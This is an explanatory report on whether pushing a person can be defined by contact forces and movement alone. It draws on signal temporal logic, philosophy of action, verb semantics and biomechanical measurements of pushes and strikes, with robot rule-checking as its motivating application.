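# Can pushing a person be defined by contact forces and movement alone?

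## What would it mean to define pushing by forces and movement alone?

An act type is a repeatable kind of act, such as pushing someone, rather than one particular push. Laws and house rules name act types such as pushing, striking and restraining, and mostly rely on people to recognise them. A physical definition of an act type would replace that recognition with a condition on measurable quantities, namely contact forces, positions, speeds and how these change over time. It would not mention causes, intentions or anyone doing the act. Whether pushing has such a definition is a question in the philosophy of action. It also matters in robotics, because software can check a rule only against data.

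Here are three events on a railway platform. In the shove, a man puts both hands on a stranger's back and drives him forward a step. In the stumble, somebody runs into the man from behind. The man's hands fly up and land on the stranger's back, and the stranger goes forward a step. In the rescue, the stranger is toppling backward. The man puts his hands on the stranger's back and presses until the stranger is upright again, and the stranger takes a step forward to steady himself.

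A short clip of the hands, the back and the step could look the same in all three cases. Anyone would call the shove a push. The stumble is less clear, but *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (Feldmann and Adrian, 2025) uses the term "unintentional pushing" for cases where a lack of space forces people into each other. A rule against pushing people should presumably allow the rescue, yet "he pushed him back onto his feet" is ordinary English. For any two of these events, anyone who defines pushing physically must either identify a difference in the forces or movements or accept that both are the same type of act.

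### Two senses of "push"

Some of the unclarity comes from the word "push" itself. The first two senses in the American Heritage Dictionary are to apply pressure against something ("pushed the door but couldn't budge it") and to move something by exerting force against it, as when someone pushes a crate aside. Merriam-Webster has a similar pair, but the division is less clean because its second sense also includes trying to move something and excludes striking. Its examples include a boulder that doesn't move however hard the speaker pushes.

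A push in the pressing sense can fail to move anything, so a record of contact force might be enough to define it. For the moving sense, the record must also include the movement of whatever gets pushed, and the pressing must be what moves it. A recording of force followed by movement establishes only the order of events, not that the pressing moved the thing.

Both dictionary definitions also include purpose. Merriam-Webster defines pushing as pressing "in order to drive or impel". The American Heritage wording is weaker, "especially for the purpose of moving it", and one of its examples, wind pushing against a sail, involves no purpose.

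### Signals and their sizes

A signal is a measured quantity that has one value at each moment of a recording. One example is a trajectory, which is the path of a body or body part through space together with its speed. Another is contact force, the force that two touching bodies exert on each other, measured in newtons (N). One newton is about the weight of a small apple. Impulse is contact force added up over the time of contact, measured in newton-seconds (Ns), and it equals the momentum that the contact transfers.

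Feldmann and Adrian measured all of these at the Jülich research centre in Germany. They lined up five volunteers, and an experimenter drove a hanging punching bag into the back of the last one. A pressure mat on the bag took readings from 2,500 cells, 34 times a second. Adding up the pressure $P$ over the mat's area $A$ gives the force, and adding up the force over time gives the impulse $J$:

$$F_n(t) = \int_A P\,dA, \qquad J = \int F_n(t)\,dt$$

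Suits with 17 motion sensors each, combined with overhead video, supplied the trajectory of every volunteer's centre of mass.

In *Effects of anthropometry, age and sex on center of pressure displacement*, Paterna, Alba and colleagues (2026) pressed a hand-held device into the backs of 72 adults with 40 N for a quarter of a second, an impulse of about 10 Ns, and nobody took a step. In *Predicting reactive stepping in response to perturbations by using a classification approach*, Emmens, van Asseldonk and colleagues (2020) pushed ten adults forward at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds at a time. The strongest push the participants absorbed without stepping averaged 11 percent of body weight, which for a 75 kg adult is about 80 N, or 16 Ns.

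The Jülich pushes were much heavier. They lasted 0.69 seconds on average, according to Feldmann, Chatagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal segmentation of motion propagation in response to an external impulse*. An impulse above 75 Ns moved the entire row when the volunteers were an elbow's distance apart, but at arm's length it took 90 Ns. If the feet didn't pass some of the momentum to the ground, an impulse of 75 Ns would set a 75 kg person moving at one metre per second.

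Contact force depends on more than the pusher's effort. The Jülich experimenter had practised three strengths of push and aimed for them throughout, but the measured impulses varied with the spacing of the row. Feldmann and Adrian suggest that a volunteer who is already touching the next person resists the bag more, and that the experimenter may have adjusted to this without noticing.

### Signal temporal logic

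Asking precisely whether a pattern of signals defines an act requires a language for describing the pattern. This report uses signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for stating what a continuous signal should do over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) presents STL as a language for specifying robot behaviour.

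The basic unit is a signal predicate, an inequality on signal values at one moment, such as $F \ge 30$ for "the contact force is at least 30 N". Experimenters use such thresholds already. Paterna and colleagues took a push to begin when the force rose through 3.5 N and to end when it fell through 1.5 N. Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "or", and through three operators that carry time bounds in seconds, counted from the current moment:

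- $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
- $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds at one moment or more between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
- $\varphi\,\mathrm{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, "until": $\psi$ comes to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi$ holds the whole time before that.

Let $F$ be the force between the man's hands and the stranger's back, and $v$ the stranger's forward speed in metres per second. Here is a first attempt at the moving sense of "push", with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

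$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\big(\,\Box_{[0,0.2]}(F \ge 30)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,1]}(v \ge 0.3)\,\big)$$

The formula requires that at some moment in the first ten seconds, the contact force is at least 30 N and stays at or above 30 N for the next 0.2 seconds, and that within one second of that moment the stranger is moving forward at 0.3 metres per second or faster. Without the condition on $v$, the formula becomes an attempt at defining the pressing sense. It does not include impulse, because a predicate takes only the values at one moment. A threshold on impulse would require computing the running total first and adding it to the recording as a separate signal.

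STL also has a measure called robustness, which is how much a recording meets or misses a formula by. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval, and for "eventually", the largest. If the lowest force during the 0.2 seconds is 36 N, the margin for that part of the formula is 6 N. For "and", robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so to calculate it for the formula above, someone would first have to put newtons and metres per second on a common scale.

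### The identical-recordings test

Suppose two events produce recordings $w$ and $w'$ that agree on every signal at every moment. Then every STL formula gets the same verdict on both:

$$w = w' \;\Rightarrow\; (w \models \varphi \;\Leftrightarrow\; w' \models \varphi)$$

where $w \models \varphi$ means that recording $w$ satisfies formula $\varphi$. The reason lies in how formulas get their truth values. A predicate depends only on the numbers, and the numbers are equal. "Not" and "and" combine verdicts that are already equal. The temporal operators draw on verdicts at other moments of the same recording, and those are equal too. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, accordingly treat a formula as a function that takes a signal as input and returns true or false for each moment.

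If two possible events produce identical recorded signals, but only one is a push, then no formula over those signals defines pushing. Changing the thresholds or lengthening the formula will not help. The argument applies to STL formulas, averages, frequency analysis and any other calculation on the recording. On some theories of verbs, the meaning of an action word is itself a pattern of forces. If so, there should be no such pair of events for "push".

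The test works in only one direction. If no such pair exists, the recordings of pushes and the recordings of everything else form two separate sets, but there may still be no STL formula that defines the boundary between them. STL formulas are finite strings with rational constants, so there are only countably many of them, while there are uncountably many ways to divide the possible recordings.

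Philosophers have long used this kind of argument. *Thick Description*, by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, retells Gilbert Ryle's case of two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at a friend. Ryle stipulates that the movements are identical, so someone who went by the movements alone could not tell which was which. This is easy to grant for a wink, since a wink is a signal to somebody and the eyelid hardly matters. Pushing is a harder case because a push acts through force, so one has to show that a push and a non-push can match in every force and movement.

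### Which signals, and for how long

The result of the test depends on what the recording includes. If it includes only $F$ and $v$, and only from the moment the hands touch the back, the shove and the stumble can produce identical recordings, since the stranger's back may receive the same force either way. If the stumble is not a push, no formula based only on this recording can define pushing.

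A pressure mat on the man's own back would register a force before his hands reach the stranger in the stumble, but not in the shove. The Jülich row is almost a laboratory version of the stumble, since everyone between the last person and the first is driven into someone else. Feldmann and colleagues divided each person's part in it into three phases: receiving the impulse, receiving it while passing it on, and only passing it on. They had no mats between the volunteers, so they worked out the moments of contact from the distance between one person's hands or chest and the next person's back. A formula can use signals of this kind to distinguish the stumble from the shove. It cannot yet distinguish the stumble from a case in which somebody bumps the man and he takes the chance to shove in the same instant, so adding a signal can separate one pair of events and still leave another pair indistinguishable.

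The rescue calls for a longer recording. Before the man touched him, the stranger was already falling backward, and a recording that starts at the touch leaves this out. With a few earlier seconds included, "until" does the job:

$$(|v| \le 0.1)\;\mathrm{U}_{[0,10]}\;(F \ge 30)$$

One possible condition is that the stranger stays nearly still until the contact force reaches 30 N, at some point in the first ten seconds. The shove can meet this condition and the rescue does not, but the condition also wrongly excludes shoving a stranger who is walking.

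A recording can also stop too early. The first formula above needs up to eleven seconds of signal, ten for the force to appear and one for the movement. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, require the signal to be long enough before giving any verdict. They also point out that STL deals with one run of a system at a time. It cannot express conditions that compare several possible runs, known as hyperproperties, and this will matter for causation.

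### Definitions and detectors

A detector is a procedure for guessing from signals whether an act occurred, and it can be right nearly every time without defining the act. The study by Emmens and colleagues contains both a definition and a detector. They counted a response to a push as a step if the vertical force under one foot fell below 20 N, the step came within two seconds of the push, and it covered at least a fifth of the length of the foot. This definition is physical, and its last condition excludes people who merely lift a foot. Separately, they trained a neural network to predict whether a step would follow, using a person's movements up to the moment when the stepping leg began to unload. It was right 91 percent of the time, and it correctly identified 79 percent of the steps and 97 percent of the responses without one.

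A step is defined independently of the network that detects it, so when the two disagree, the network is wrong. Pushing has no agreed definition, so researchers usually rely on human judgement instead. A formula that matched human judges in 91 percent of recordings would be a good detector, but to be a definition it would also have to be right about the other 9 percent and about possible cases nobody has filmed. Emmens and colleagues could leave out awkward cases, as they did when a foot left the ground but the other two conditions failed, but a rule of conduct has to cover such cases.

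A condition is necessary for pushing if every push meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a push. A definition must state a condition that is both. Some contact force is plausibly necessary for pushing a person in the bodily sense, but it is not sufficient, since handshakes involve it too. The first formula above is not sufficient if the rescue is not a push. It is also not necessary for pushing in the pressing sense, because the 10 Ns pushes that Paterna and colleagues delivered would by themselves give a 70 kg body a speed of only about 0.14 metres per second, well below the 0.3 that the formula requires.

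A condition that is only necessary or only sufficient for pushing can still be useful. Software can rule out a push when a necessary condition isn't met, and can establish that a push took place when a sufficient condition is met.

### Why robots raise the question

Engineers already write constraints on robots in STL. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to robots that run on large pretrained models. Keeping a set distance from the nearest obstacle is easy to write this way because distance is a number. A ban on pushing people is harder to write than it looks, because a formula can refer to an act without defining it. For example, *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) shows how to state a ban on collecting personal information without a court's authorisation. Its formulas represent the collecting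 with a single letter that is true or false at each moment, and the logic does not define what makes it true.

"Never push a person" could be written in one line in the same style, with a letter standing for "push". STL also allows this, since Maler and Ničković include true-or-false propositions alongside numerical inequalities. A human referee could decide afterwards whether the proposition was true. A robot that has to check the ban while it moves needs to replace the letter with a condition on joint torques, skin pressure and camera positions. Tumova and colleagues describe methods that learn such formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. A formula learned this way is a detector, and whether it also defines pushing depends on cases outside the examples.

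## Why think a push is nothing more than a pattern of force?

A formula that software learns from examples only detects pushes, but it could define them if "push" meant a pattern of forces. Gärdenfors and Warglien (2012) defend a similar view in *Using Conceptual Spaces to Model Actions and Events*. They describe an action as a pattern of forces and argue that people sort actions largely by the forces they perceive in them. On their account, people tell walking from running by the different forces that drive the legs. A physical definition of pushing needs the stronger claim that only force matters. If that were true, the identical-recordings test would have no counterexample for pushing.

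### Actions as regions in a space

The thesis is part of a general theory of concepts. Gärdenfors, in *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, treats each concept as a region in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. The space of colours has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and "red" is a region of it. He proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member:

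$$x, y \in C \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,y \in C \quad \text{for every } \lambda \in [0,1]$$

If two tomatoes are red, a tomato with a colour between theirs is red too. Vowels behave similarly. Two frequencies in the sound are usually enough to identify a vowel, and on a plot of those frequencies, the examples of each American English vowel fill a convex region.

Suppose an action had only two measurements, average contact force and duration. If 50 N for 0.4 seconds on someone's back is a push, and so is 150 N for 0.8 seconds, then convexity implies that 100 N for 0.6 seconds is also a push. Describing a real action takes many more measurements, since several body parts exert forces at once and the forces change from moment to moment.

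Gärdenfors gives a reason to expect convexity. If people remember a typical example of each concept and assign every new case to the nearest one, the resulting regions are convex. A child who had learned a typical push, slap and pull could then classify new cases without learning where each boundary runs.

Convexity would also make a definition easier to write. For a recording with finitely many samples, a finite list of linear inequalities can approximate any bounded convex region as closely as desired, and STL's signal predicates are inequalities.

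Whether pushes form a convex region depends on how we describe the forces. Suppose one person is pushed northward on the back with 100 N and another is pushed southward on the chest with 100 N. If we measure direction by compass, the two forces average to zero, which isn't a push. If we measure it relative to the skin, both forces point into the body, and so does their average. So the thesis can't be tested on pushing until someone chooses the dimensions for describing force.

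### The evidence for convex regions

Most of the evidence concerns people moving on their own. Gärdenfors (2020), in *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces*, cites experiments by Giese and Lappe, who recorded actions such as walking, running, limping and marching. They mixed the joint positions to make films of in-between movements and asked viewers to categorise them. Gärdenfors thinks the data clearly support convexity, although the experiments were not about it.

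He also cites Slobin and colleagues, who showed speakers of English, Polish, Spanish and Basque 34 clips of people walking, running, jumping and so on, and asked for the most precise word for the movement in each. In every language, a two-dimensional map based on the answers had four separate convex regions, for walking, running, crawling, and less usual movements such as leaping and galloping.

None of this shows that people sort actions by force. Giese and Lappe mixed positions, and because acceleration is the second derivative of position, a film halfway between two movements is also halfway between their accelerations and, with the masses fixed, their net forces. Their result would therefore look the same whether viewers relied on movement or on force. The map of clips is weak evidence because four well-separated clusters on a flat map are likely to look convex whatever produced them.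 These actions also didn't involve people touching each other.

Gärdenfors and Warglien call their evidence indirect. In the earlier paper, Gärdenfors concedes there is not much direct evidence that people represent actions as force patterns.

### What "hit", "push", "pull" and "press" specify

The most exact version of the force view comes from linguistics. *Hitting the nail on the head* (Goldschmidt and Zwarts, 2016) analyses German verbs such as *schlagen* (hit), *drücken* (push), *ziehen* (pull) and *pressen* (press). It calls these force verbs because each can describe one thing exerting a physical force on another without implying that the other changes. "Throw", "break" and "drag" are not force verbs, since they imply a change.

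In their analysis, an event of this kind has a path $p$, which gives the force $p(t)$ that the agent exerts at each moment $t$ on the patient (the linguists' term for whoever or whatever the act affects). Each force has a magnitude, a direction and a point of origin. The origin has to lie on the patient's surface, so the definition requires contact. The path can stay in one place, as it does when a person pushes a parked car without moving it.

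Two conditions describe the timing of the force:

$$\text{continuous}(p) \iff \forall t\; |p(t)| > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{punctual}(p) \iff \exists!\,t\; |p(t)| > 0$$

A continuous force is above zero at every moment of the event, and a punctual one at exactly one moment. For direction, imagine the force as an arrow starting at the patient's surface. It points into the patient if stretching or shrinking it could put its tip inside, and away from the patient if no stretching or shrinking could. The verbs then differ as follows:

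| Verb | Timing of the force | Direction of the force | Anything further |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | punctual | into the patient | none |
| push | continuous | into the patient | none |
| pull | continuous | away from the patient | none |
| press (*pressen*) | continuous | into the patient | more intense than a push |
| rub | continuous | into the patient | the point of contact moves |

The entry for "rub" comes from a handout in which Goldschmidt and Zwarts add the condition that the force never has the same origin at two different moments.

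"Hard" applies to an event if the force exceeds some comparison value $M$ at least once, and "lightly" applies if the force stays below $M$ throughout. These conditions translate almost directly into STL. If $F$ is the magnitude of the force and $T$ is the length of the event, "hard" is $\Diamond_{[0,T]}(F > M)$ and "lightly" is $\Box_{[0,T]}(F < M)$. If $F_n$ is the part of the force that points into the patient, "push" is roughly $\Box_{[0,T]}(F_n > 0)$. But the force recording doesn't determine $M$, which depends on the comparison the speaker has in mind. For example, a hard push on a doorbell would be a light push on a stalled car.

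None of the definitions requires the patient to move, which explains why someone can push a door that stays shut. For "push the door shut", Goldschmidt and Zwarts add a second event, the door's movement, and a causal relation between the push and that movement. The relation holds if the total force on the door points in the direction of the movement but would not without the agent's force. Their analysis therefore matches the two dictionary senses, and only the sense that involves movement needs causation.

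They support the split with a survey of 158 German speakers. For sentences like "Maria hits hard on the nail", 65 percent of the ratings were favourable, compared with 31 percent when the sentence also named a result, as in "Maria hits the nail hard into the wall". Their explanation is that once the forces have been combined to produce a movement, "hard" can no longer describe the agent's own force. They say the restriction is still poorly understood, and they tested it only in German.

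Two of the definitions misdescribe real contact. A force that is above zero for only an instant has zero impulse, so a blow with a punctual force, taken literally, could not move anything. The direction condition also counts some pulls as pushes. If a man hooks his hand around the back of a stranger's neck and draws him closer, his palm presses into the neck the whole time, so by the definition he is pushing. One could add that a push must point away from the pusher's body, but then the definition would have to identify the pusher.

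### Setting something moving and keeping it moving

The linguist Leonard Talmy developed the study of force in language, which he called "force dynamics". In his analysis, one thing tends toward motion or rest and another opposes it. In "the ball kept rolling despite the stiff grass", the ball tends to roll and the grass resists.

Talmy (2000) points out in *The Semantics of Causation* that "I pushed the box across the ice" can describe two different events. The speaker may walk along with the box and keep it moving (extended causation), or set it in motion and stay put (onset causation).

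A brief push at the onset and a steady push all the way across produce very different recordings. Friction on a 20 kg box might be about 10 N, a twentieth of its weight. An onset push of 40 Ns, such as 200 N for a fifth of a second, sends the box off at nearly two metres per second, and it slides almost four metres before stopping. The contact force is zero for most of that distance. To keep the box moving at a steady speed, the person pushing has to supply about 10 N all the way across.

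People can push each other in both ways. The shove on the platform is an onset push, while a guard who walks someone to the exit with a hand on their back gives an extended push. A formula for the moving sense has to cover both, so it can't require contact throughout the movement. Goldschmidt and Zwarts's analysis can cover both because it separates the pushing from the resulting movement and requires continuous force only for the pushing.

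### Can movement stand in for force?

It would be convenient if a push could be identified from movement alone, because cameras are much more common than pressure mats. The psychologist Sverker Runeson argued that the movements in an action contain enough information to identify the forces behind it, an idea he called the kinematic specification of dynamics.

The idea builds on experiments by Gunnar Johansson, who attached lights to the joints of actors dressed in black and filmed them in a dark room. Viewers who saw only the moving dots recognised walking, running or dancing within tenths of a second. In 1981, Runeson and Gunnar Frykholm used similar films of a person lifting objects weighing 2 to 20 kg. According to Gärdenfors, viewers judged the weights very accurately even though they couldn't see the objects. A second paper, from 1983, extended the principle to people's expectations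 and attempts to deceive.

Mechanics explains part of this success. A 75 kg adult who pushes on a wall with 100 N at a height of 1.4 metres has to lean until their centre of mass is about 19 cm in front of the point where the ground's support acts. But that point isn't visible. If the adult stands with one foot 60 cm behind the other and their centre of mass above the front foot, they can hold the same posture while pushing with any force from zero to about 300 N, depending on how much weight rests on each foot.

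Calculating forces from video raises a related difficulty. Gärdenfors's slides for the talk *How can robots generalize actions?* derive force patterns from positions using $F = ma$, which gives the net force on each part of the body. When a stranger stands firm against a push, the net force on the stranger is zero, because friction at the feet cancels the force from the hands. Identifying a push in the pressing sense requires knowing the force from the hands on its own.

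Siskind (2011), in *Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception using Force Dynamics*, argues that movement is the wrong basis for defining verbs. Earlier programs, including one of his own, recognised "pick up" from a movement profile in which a hand approaches a block at rest and then the hand and block move away together. These programs are sensitive to the angle and speed of the hand, which make no difference to whether someone picks up a block. They can also mistake other events for a "pick up". In one of Siskind's films, a hand moves a block up to another block and then away again. The second half of this movement matches the second half of a "pick up", although the hand has been holding the block all along.

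Siskind defines "pick up" as a change in what supports the block. The block first rests on something and is then attached to the hand. Support also distinguishes putting something down from dropping it, because a dropped object moves for a while with nothing holding it up.

Siskind tested a program called LEONARD on 35 films, five for each of seven verbs. It missed six events and reported none that hadn't happened. Four of the misses were for "assemble", which it recognised in only one film out of five. The test was small, used a single performer, and didn't include "push". Siskind calls his definitions precise, because a machine can apply them, but does not claim that they are accurate.

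LEONARD had no force sensors, so it inferred contact, attachment and support from video, using assumptions, for example that unsupported objects fall. Siskind and Runeson therefore agree that a film contains a lot of information about forces. But a frame often had several consistent interpretations, and LEONARD chose the simplest, breaking ties arbitrarily.

A stage fight shows that movement alone isn't enough to define a push. An actor's hands land on a colleague's back with almost no force, and the colleague throws himself forward. If the performance is good enough, every movement matches that of a real shove, so a definition based only on movement would have to count it as one. Adding contact force to the definition excludes it.

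### What the force view leaves out

Adding force to the recording deals with the stage fight, but the theory behind the force view includes more than force. *Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs* (Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera, 2012) presents a two-vector model of how people represent events, with a patient, a force vector, and a result vector for the change in the patient. When Oscar pushes a table, he supplies the force and the result is the table's movement, which also depends on its weight and on friction. If he pushes a door that doesn't open, the door's counterforce cancels his force.

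They also propose that a verb's meaning depends on only one domain, such as force, location or temperature. "Push" belongs to force and "move" to location. If we hear that Oscar pushed the table, we can still ask what happened to it, and if we hear that the table moved, we can still ask how that happened. If this is right, "push" refers only to a region of forces.

However, Warglien and colleagues distinguish the force that reaches the patient from the agent's action. The same force on an object could come from kicking, shoving or leaning, so they conclude that a fuller description of an event must include the agent's action too. Their linguistic evidence is that we can say John hit the window with a ball, but not that he "kicked the window with the ball". "Hit" describes the force that arrives at the window, while "kick" describes what John does with his foot. By this test "push" is like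 "hit", since we can say that a man pushed a stranger with a suitcase. This favours defining a push by the force at the stranger's back.

But such a definition leaves open who did the pushing. In the model, an agent is whatever generates the force, directly or through an instrument, and even a storm can be one. In the stumble, the agent might be the man whose hands land on the stranger, or the person who ran into that man, with the man as the instrument. The force on the stranger's back is the same under either description.

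The model also has a causal mapping, a function that takes the agent's force and any counterforces and gives the result. Gärdenfors suggests that people generally expect larger forces to have larger results, small changes in force to make small differences, and intermediate forces to have intermediate results. He notes exceptions, such as a stick that bends and then suddenly snaps. Another exception is a person who absorbs one push but has to take a step after a slightly stronger one.

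We can use the mapping to work out what would have happened if the force had been different. We can't do this from a recording, because it contains only one force and one result, and many mappings fit that pair. Suppose the stranger on the platform was about to step forward anyway. The mapping then gives a step even for a force of zero, yet the recording could be identical to that of a shove. Talmy would not say that the force caused the step, because he requires that the second event would not have happened without the first, other things being equal.

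Gärdenfors says that the forces in the theory are psychological constructs rather than Newtonian forces, and he includes social and emotional pressure among them. Even if people sort actions into convex regions of perceived force, a formula in newtons would define the same categories only if perceived force closely matched measured force. The lifting experiments suggest a close match for weights, but they did not test pushes between people.

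A defender of the force view can accept all of this and keep the pressing sense, in which the shove, the stumble and the rescue are all pushes because in each case hands press into the stranger's back. This position is consistent, but a rule against pushing people would then need an exception for the rescue, and the exception would have to mention something other than the force. The defender would also have to decide which person is the agent before using Goldschmidt and Zwarts's formula, because it applies to the force that the agent exerts on the patient.

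## Can a formula over force and movement separate a push from a strike?

Goldschmidt and Zwarts separate hitting from pushing by timing alone. Their definition treats a hit as lasting a single instant, but real blows last longer. A formula applied to recordings therefore needs an actual duration, and forensic and sports laboratories have measured enough blows to suggest one.

### Force over time in strikes and shoves

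In *Biomechanical assessment of various punching techniques*, Adamec, Hofer and colleagues (2020) asked 50 adults without combat training to hit a padded force plate hard with the fist, the edge of the hand and the open palm. The plate recorded force 10,000 times a second, and a high-speed camera timed the hand over its last 10 cm. The first three rows below give the averages for the dominant hand, and the other rows give pushes that experimenters applied to standing people.

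| Contact | Force | Contact time | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm strike | peak 2,215 N | 0.015 s | 15.0 Ns |
| Edge-of-hand strike | peak 1,864 N | 0.015 s | 12.4 Ns |
| Fist punch | peak 1,523 N | 0.026 s | 19.6 Ns |
| Push used by Paterna and colleagues | steady 40 N | 0.25 s | 10 Ns |
| Strongest push a 75 kg adult absorbs without stepping, from Emmens and colleagues | steady 80 N | 0.2 s | 16 Ns |
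| Push of average length that moves a whole row, from Feldmann and Adrian | about 110 N on average | 0.69 s | 75 Ns |

Impulse doesn't separate pushes from strikes. The palm strike and the 80 N push deliver almost the same impulse, although the strike's peak force is nearly 28 times as high. Either one would set a 75 kg person moving at about 0.2 metres per second if no other force acted on them.

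Peak force separates pushes from strikes better, but the ranges overlap. According to *Pushing and Pulling*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety, workers braced against a firm structure can push with up to 675 N. The weakest fist punch that Adamec and colleagues analysed peaked at 495 N.

Contact time separates pushes from strikes most clearly. The longest strike in the analysis lasted 0.049 seconds, and the average Jülich push lasted 14 times as long. The pad lowered the strikes' peak force and made them longer, so blows to a bare head should be even shorter.

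Ranking strikes by a single number can also mislead. In *Performance Level and Strike Type during Ground and Pound Determine Impact Characteristics* (Beranek, Stastny and colleagues, 2022), 81 people trained in self-defence struck a force plate on the floor from a kneeling position. In the study's reconstructed typical force curves, palm strikes had the highest peak force and elbow strikes the highest impulse. The curve for a straight punch had two peaks, the second about a hundredth of a second after the start.

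Recording curves this short requires fast sensors. The mat in the Jülich experiments took a reading every 0.029 seconds, so a palm strike of average length could begin and end between two readings.

Some contacts are longer than these strikes but shorter than the pushes. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests a controller that keeps humanoid robots on their feet, using simulated "pushes" of 50 to 300 N that last 0.1 seconds. *Biomechanical Comparisons of Two Types of Tuina in Treating Lumbar Disc Herniation* reports that in tuina, a Chinese manual therapy, fast thrusts averaged 580 N over 0.15 seconds and slow ones 220 N over 0.3 seconds. A rule for people would presumably count neither kind of thrust as a push or a strike.

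### A formula for a strike

A strike involves a fast approach, a high force and a quick release. Let $u$ be the speed at which the hand approaches the other person's body, in metres per second, and let $F$ be the part of the hand's force that points into that body. With illustrative thresholds, the formula is:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\Big(u \ge 4\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,0.05]}\big(F \ge 300\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,0.05]}(F \le 10)\big)\Big)$$

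At some moment in the first ten seconds, the hand is approaching at 4 metres per second or faster. The force reaches 300 N within the next 0.05 seconds, then drops to 10 N or less within another 0.05 seconds.

These thresholds fit the strikes that Adamec and colleagues analysed. The slowest hand moved at 4.4 metres per second, the lowest peak force was 347 N, and every contact lasted less than 0.05 seconds. But the volunteers were hitting hard. A light slap on the cheek is also a strike, and its force could easily stay below 300 N. A vigorous high five could meet every condition, though few people would call it striking someone.

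It is also possible to draw a similar line without any durations. Wang, Shen and Weng (2023), in *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd*, simulate people as circles with a radius of 0.2 metres and divide their physical contacts into collisions and pushing. If $p_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of person $i$, and $r_i$ is the radius, the conditions for two people in contact are:

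$$\text{collision: } (v_i - v_j)\cdot(p_i - p_j) < 0 \qquad\quad \text{pushing: } \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert < r_i + r_j$$

In Wang and colleagues' model, a collision happens when two people touch while still moving closer together, and pushing happens when the circles representing them overlap. One contact can meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues call the collisions passive and the pushing active, but neither condition depends on what anyone is doing. If a crowd squeezes two people together, they count as pushing each other. This is harmless in a simulation, where the categories only determine how the forces are calculated, but it would not work as a definition of pushing.

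### A formula for a push

A push in the moving sense needs sustained force toward the person, followed by movement in the same direction. The formula at the start of this report tested for movement with a speed threshold, but someone who sways forward and back can exceed that threshold without going anywhere. A distance threshold is better, though it requires comparing the person's positions at two moments.

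In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) write a signal predicate as $f(w_1, \dots, w_K) > 0$, where $w_1$ to $w_K$ are signal values at the same moment. The function $f$ can, for example, multiply force by speed to get power, but it can't subtract the position a second ago from the position now.

The simplest solution, as with impulse, is to add distance to the recording as a derived signal. Let $x$ be the position of the person's centre of mass, measured along the direction in which the force points when contact begins. The distance moved over the last second is:

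$$d(t) = x(t) - x(t-1)$$

In *Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds*, Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes (2025) calculate each person's speed from their positions 0.05 seconds before and after a given moment, and acceleration from speed in the same way. They count someone as moved by a push if the centre of mass accelerates forward at more than 0.3 metres per second squared and, at some later moment, the centre of mass, the hip and the base of the neck all move forward faster than 0.05 metres per second. Feldmann and colleagues had chosen these thresholds in an earlier experiment on a row of pushed people, by comparing the results with video. In that experiment, the condition wrongly picked out one person and missed four, mostly people already touching a neighbour. The condition assumes that a push has just taken place, so it can identify who moved but doesn't define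 a push.

Ahmad and Jeannin propose a logic that combines part of STL with differential equations. A model can then contain $x' = v$ and $J' = F$, which makes distance and impulse ordinary variables. The logic is meant for proving that every run of a modelled system meets a condition, so the force would have to come from the model too. If a pressure mat has recorded the force, it is easier to compute distance and impulse before evaluating the formula.

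With $d$ added to the recording, the push formula is:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\big(\,\Box_{[0,0.2]}(F \ge 30)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[1,1]}(d \ge 0.1)\,\big)$$

The force condition (30 N for 0.2 seconds) is the same as in the earlier formula. But the person must now be at least 10 cm further in the direction of the force exactly one second after the 0.2 seconds begin. These thresholds are also illustrative, but not arbitrary. For a 75 kg adult, 30 N is about 4 percent of body weight, the weakest push that Emmens and colleagues tried. In another of their methods, Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes ignored anyone who moved forward by 6.5 cm or less.

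No unbroken contact can satisfy both formulas, because the push formula requires 0.2 seconds of force and the strike formula requires a release within 0.05 seconds of a high force. The simulated robot pushes are too short for the push formula, and too long for the strike formula unless the force drops sharply after a late peak.

### Robustness for one shove

To calculate how well a shove meets this formula, suppose it is recorded ten times a second. The force on the stranger's back is 0 N when the hands arrive, then 40, 90, 120, 110, 80, 35 and 0 N, which gives an impulse of 47.5 N·s.

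One way to put newtons and metres on a common scale is to divide each margin by its threshold, so that 60 N scores 1 (30 N above the threshold of 30 N) and 20 cm also scores 1. The formula allows the push to start at any moment, so each possible start gets its own score:

| Start | Lowest force in the next 0.2 s | Distance moved in the next second | Force margin | Distance margin | Smaller margin |
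|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 40 N | 0.38 m | 0.33 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 s | 90 N | 0.39 m | 2.0 | 2.9 | **2.0** |
| 0.3 s | 80 N | 0.37 m | 1.67 | 2.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 s | 35 N | 0.34 m | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.17 |

The other starts score −1 because the force is zero at some point in the following 0.2 seconds. The robustness of the recording is the highest of these scores, 2.0. The verdict would not change if every force reading were wrong by less than 60 N and every distance by less than 20 cm.

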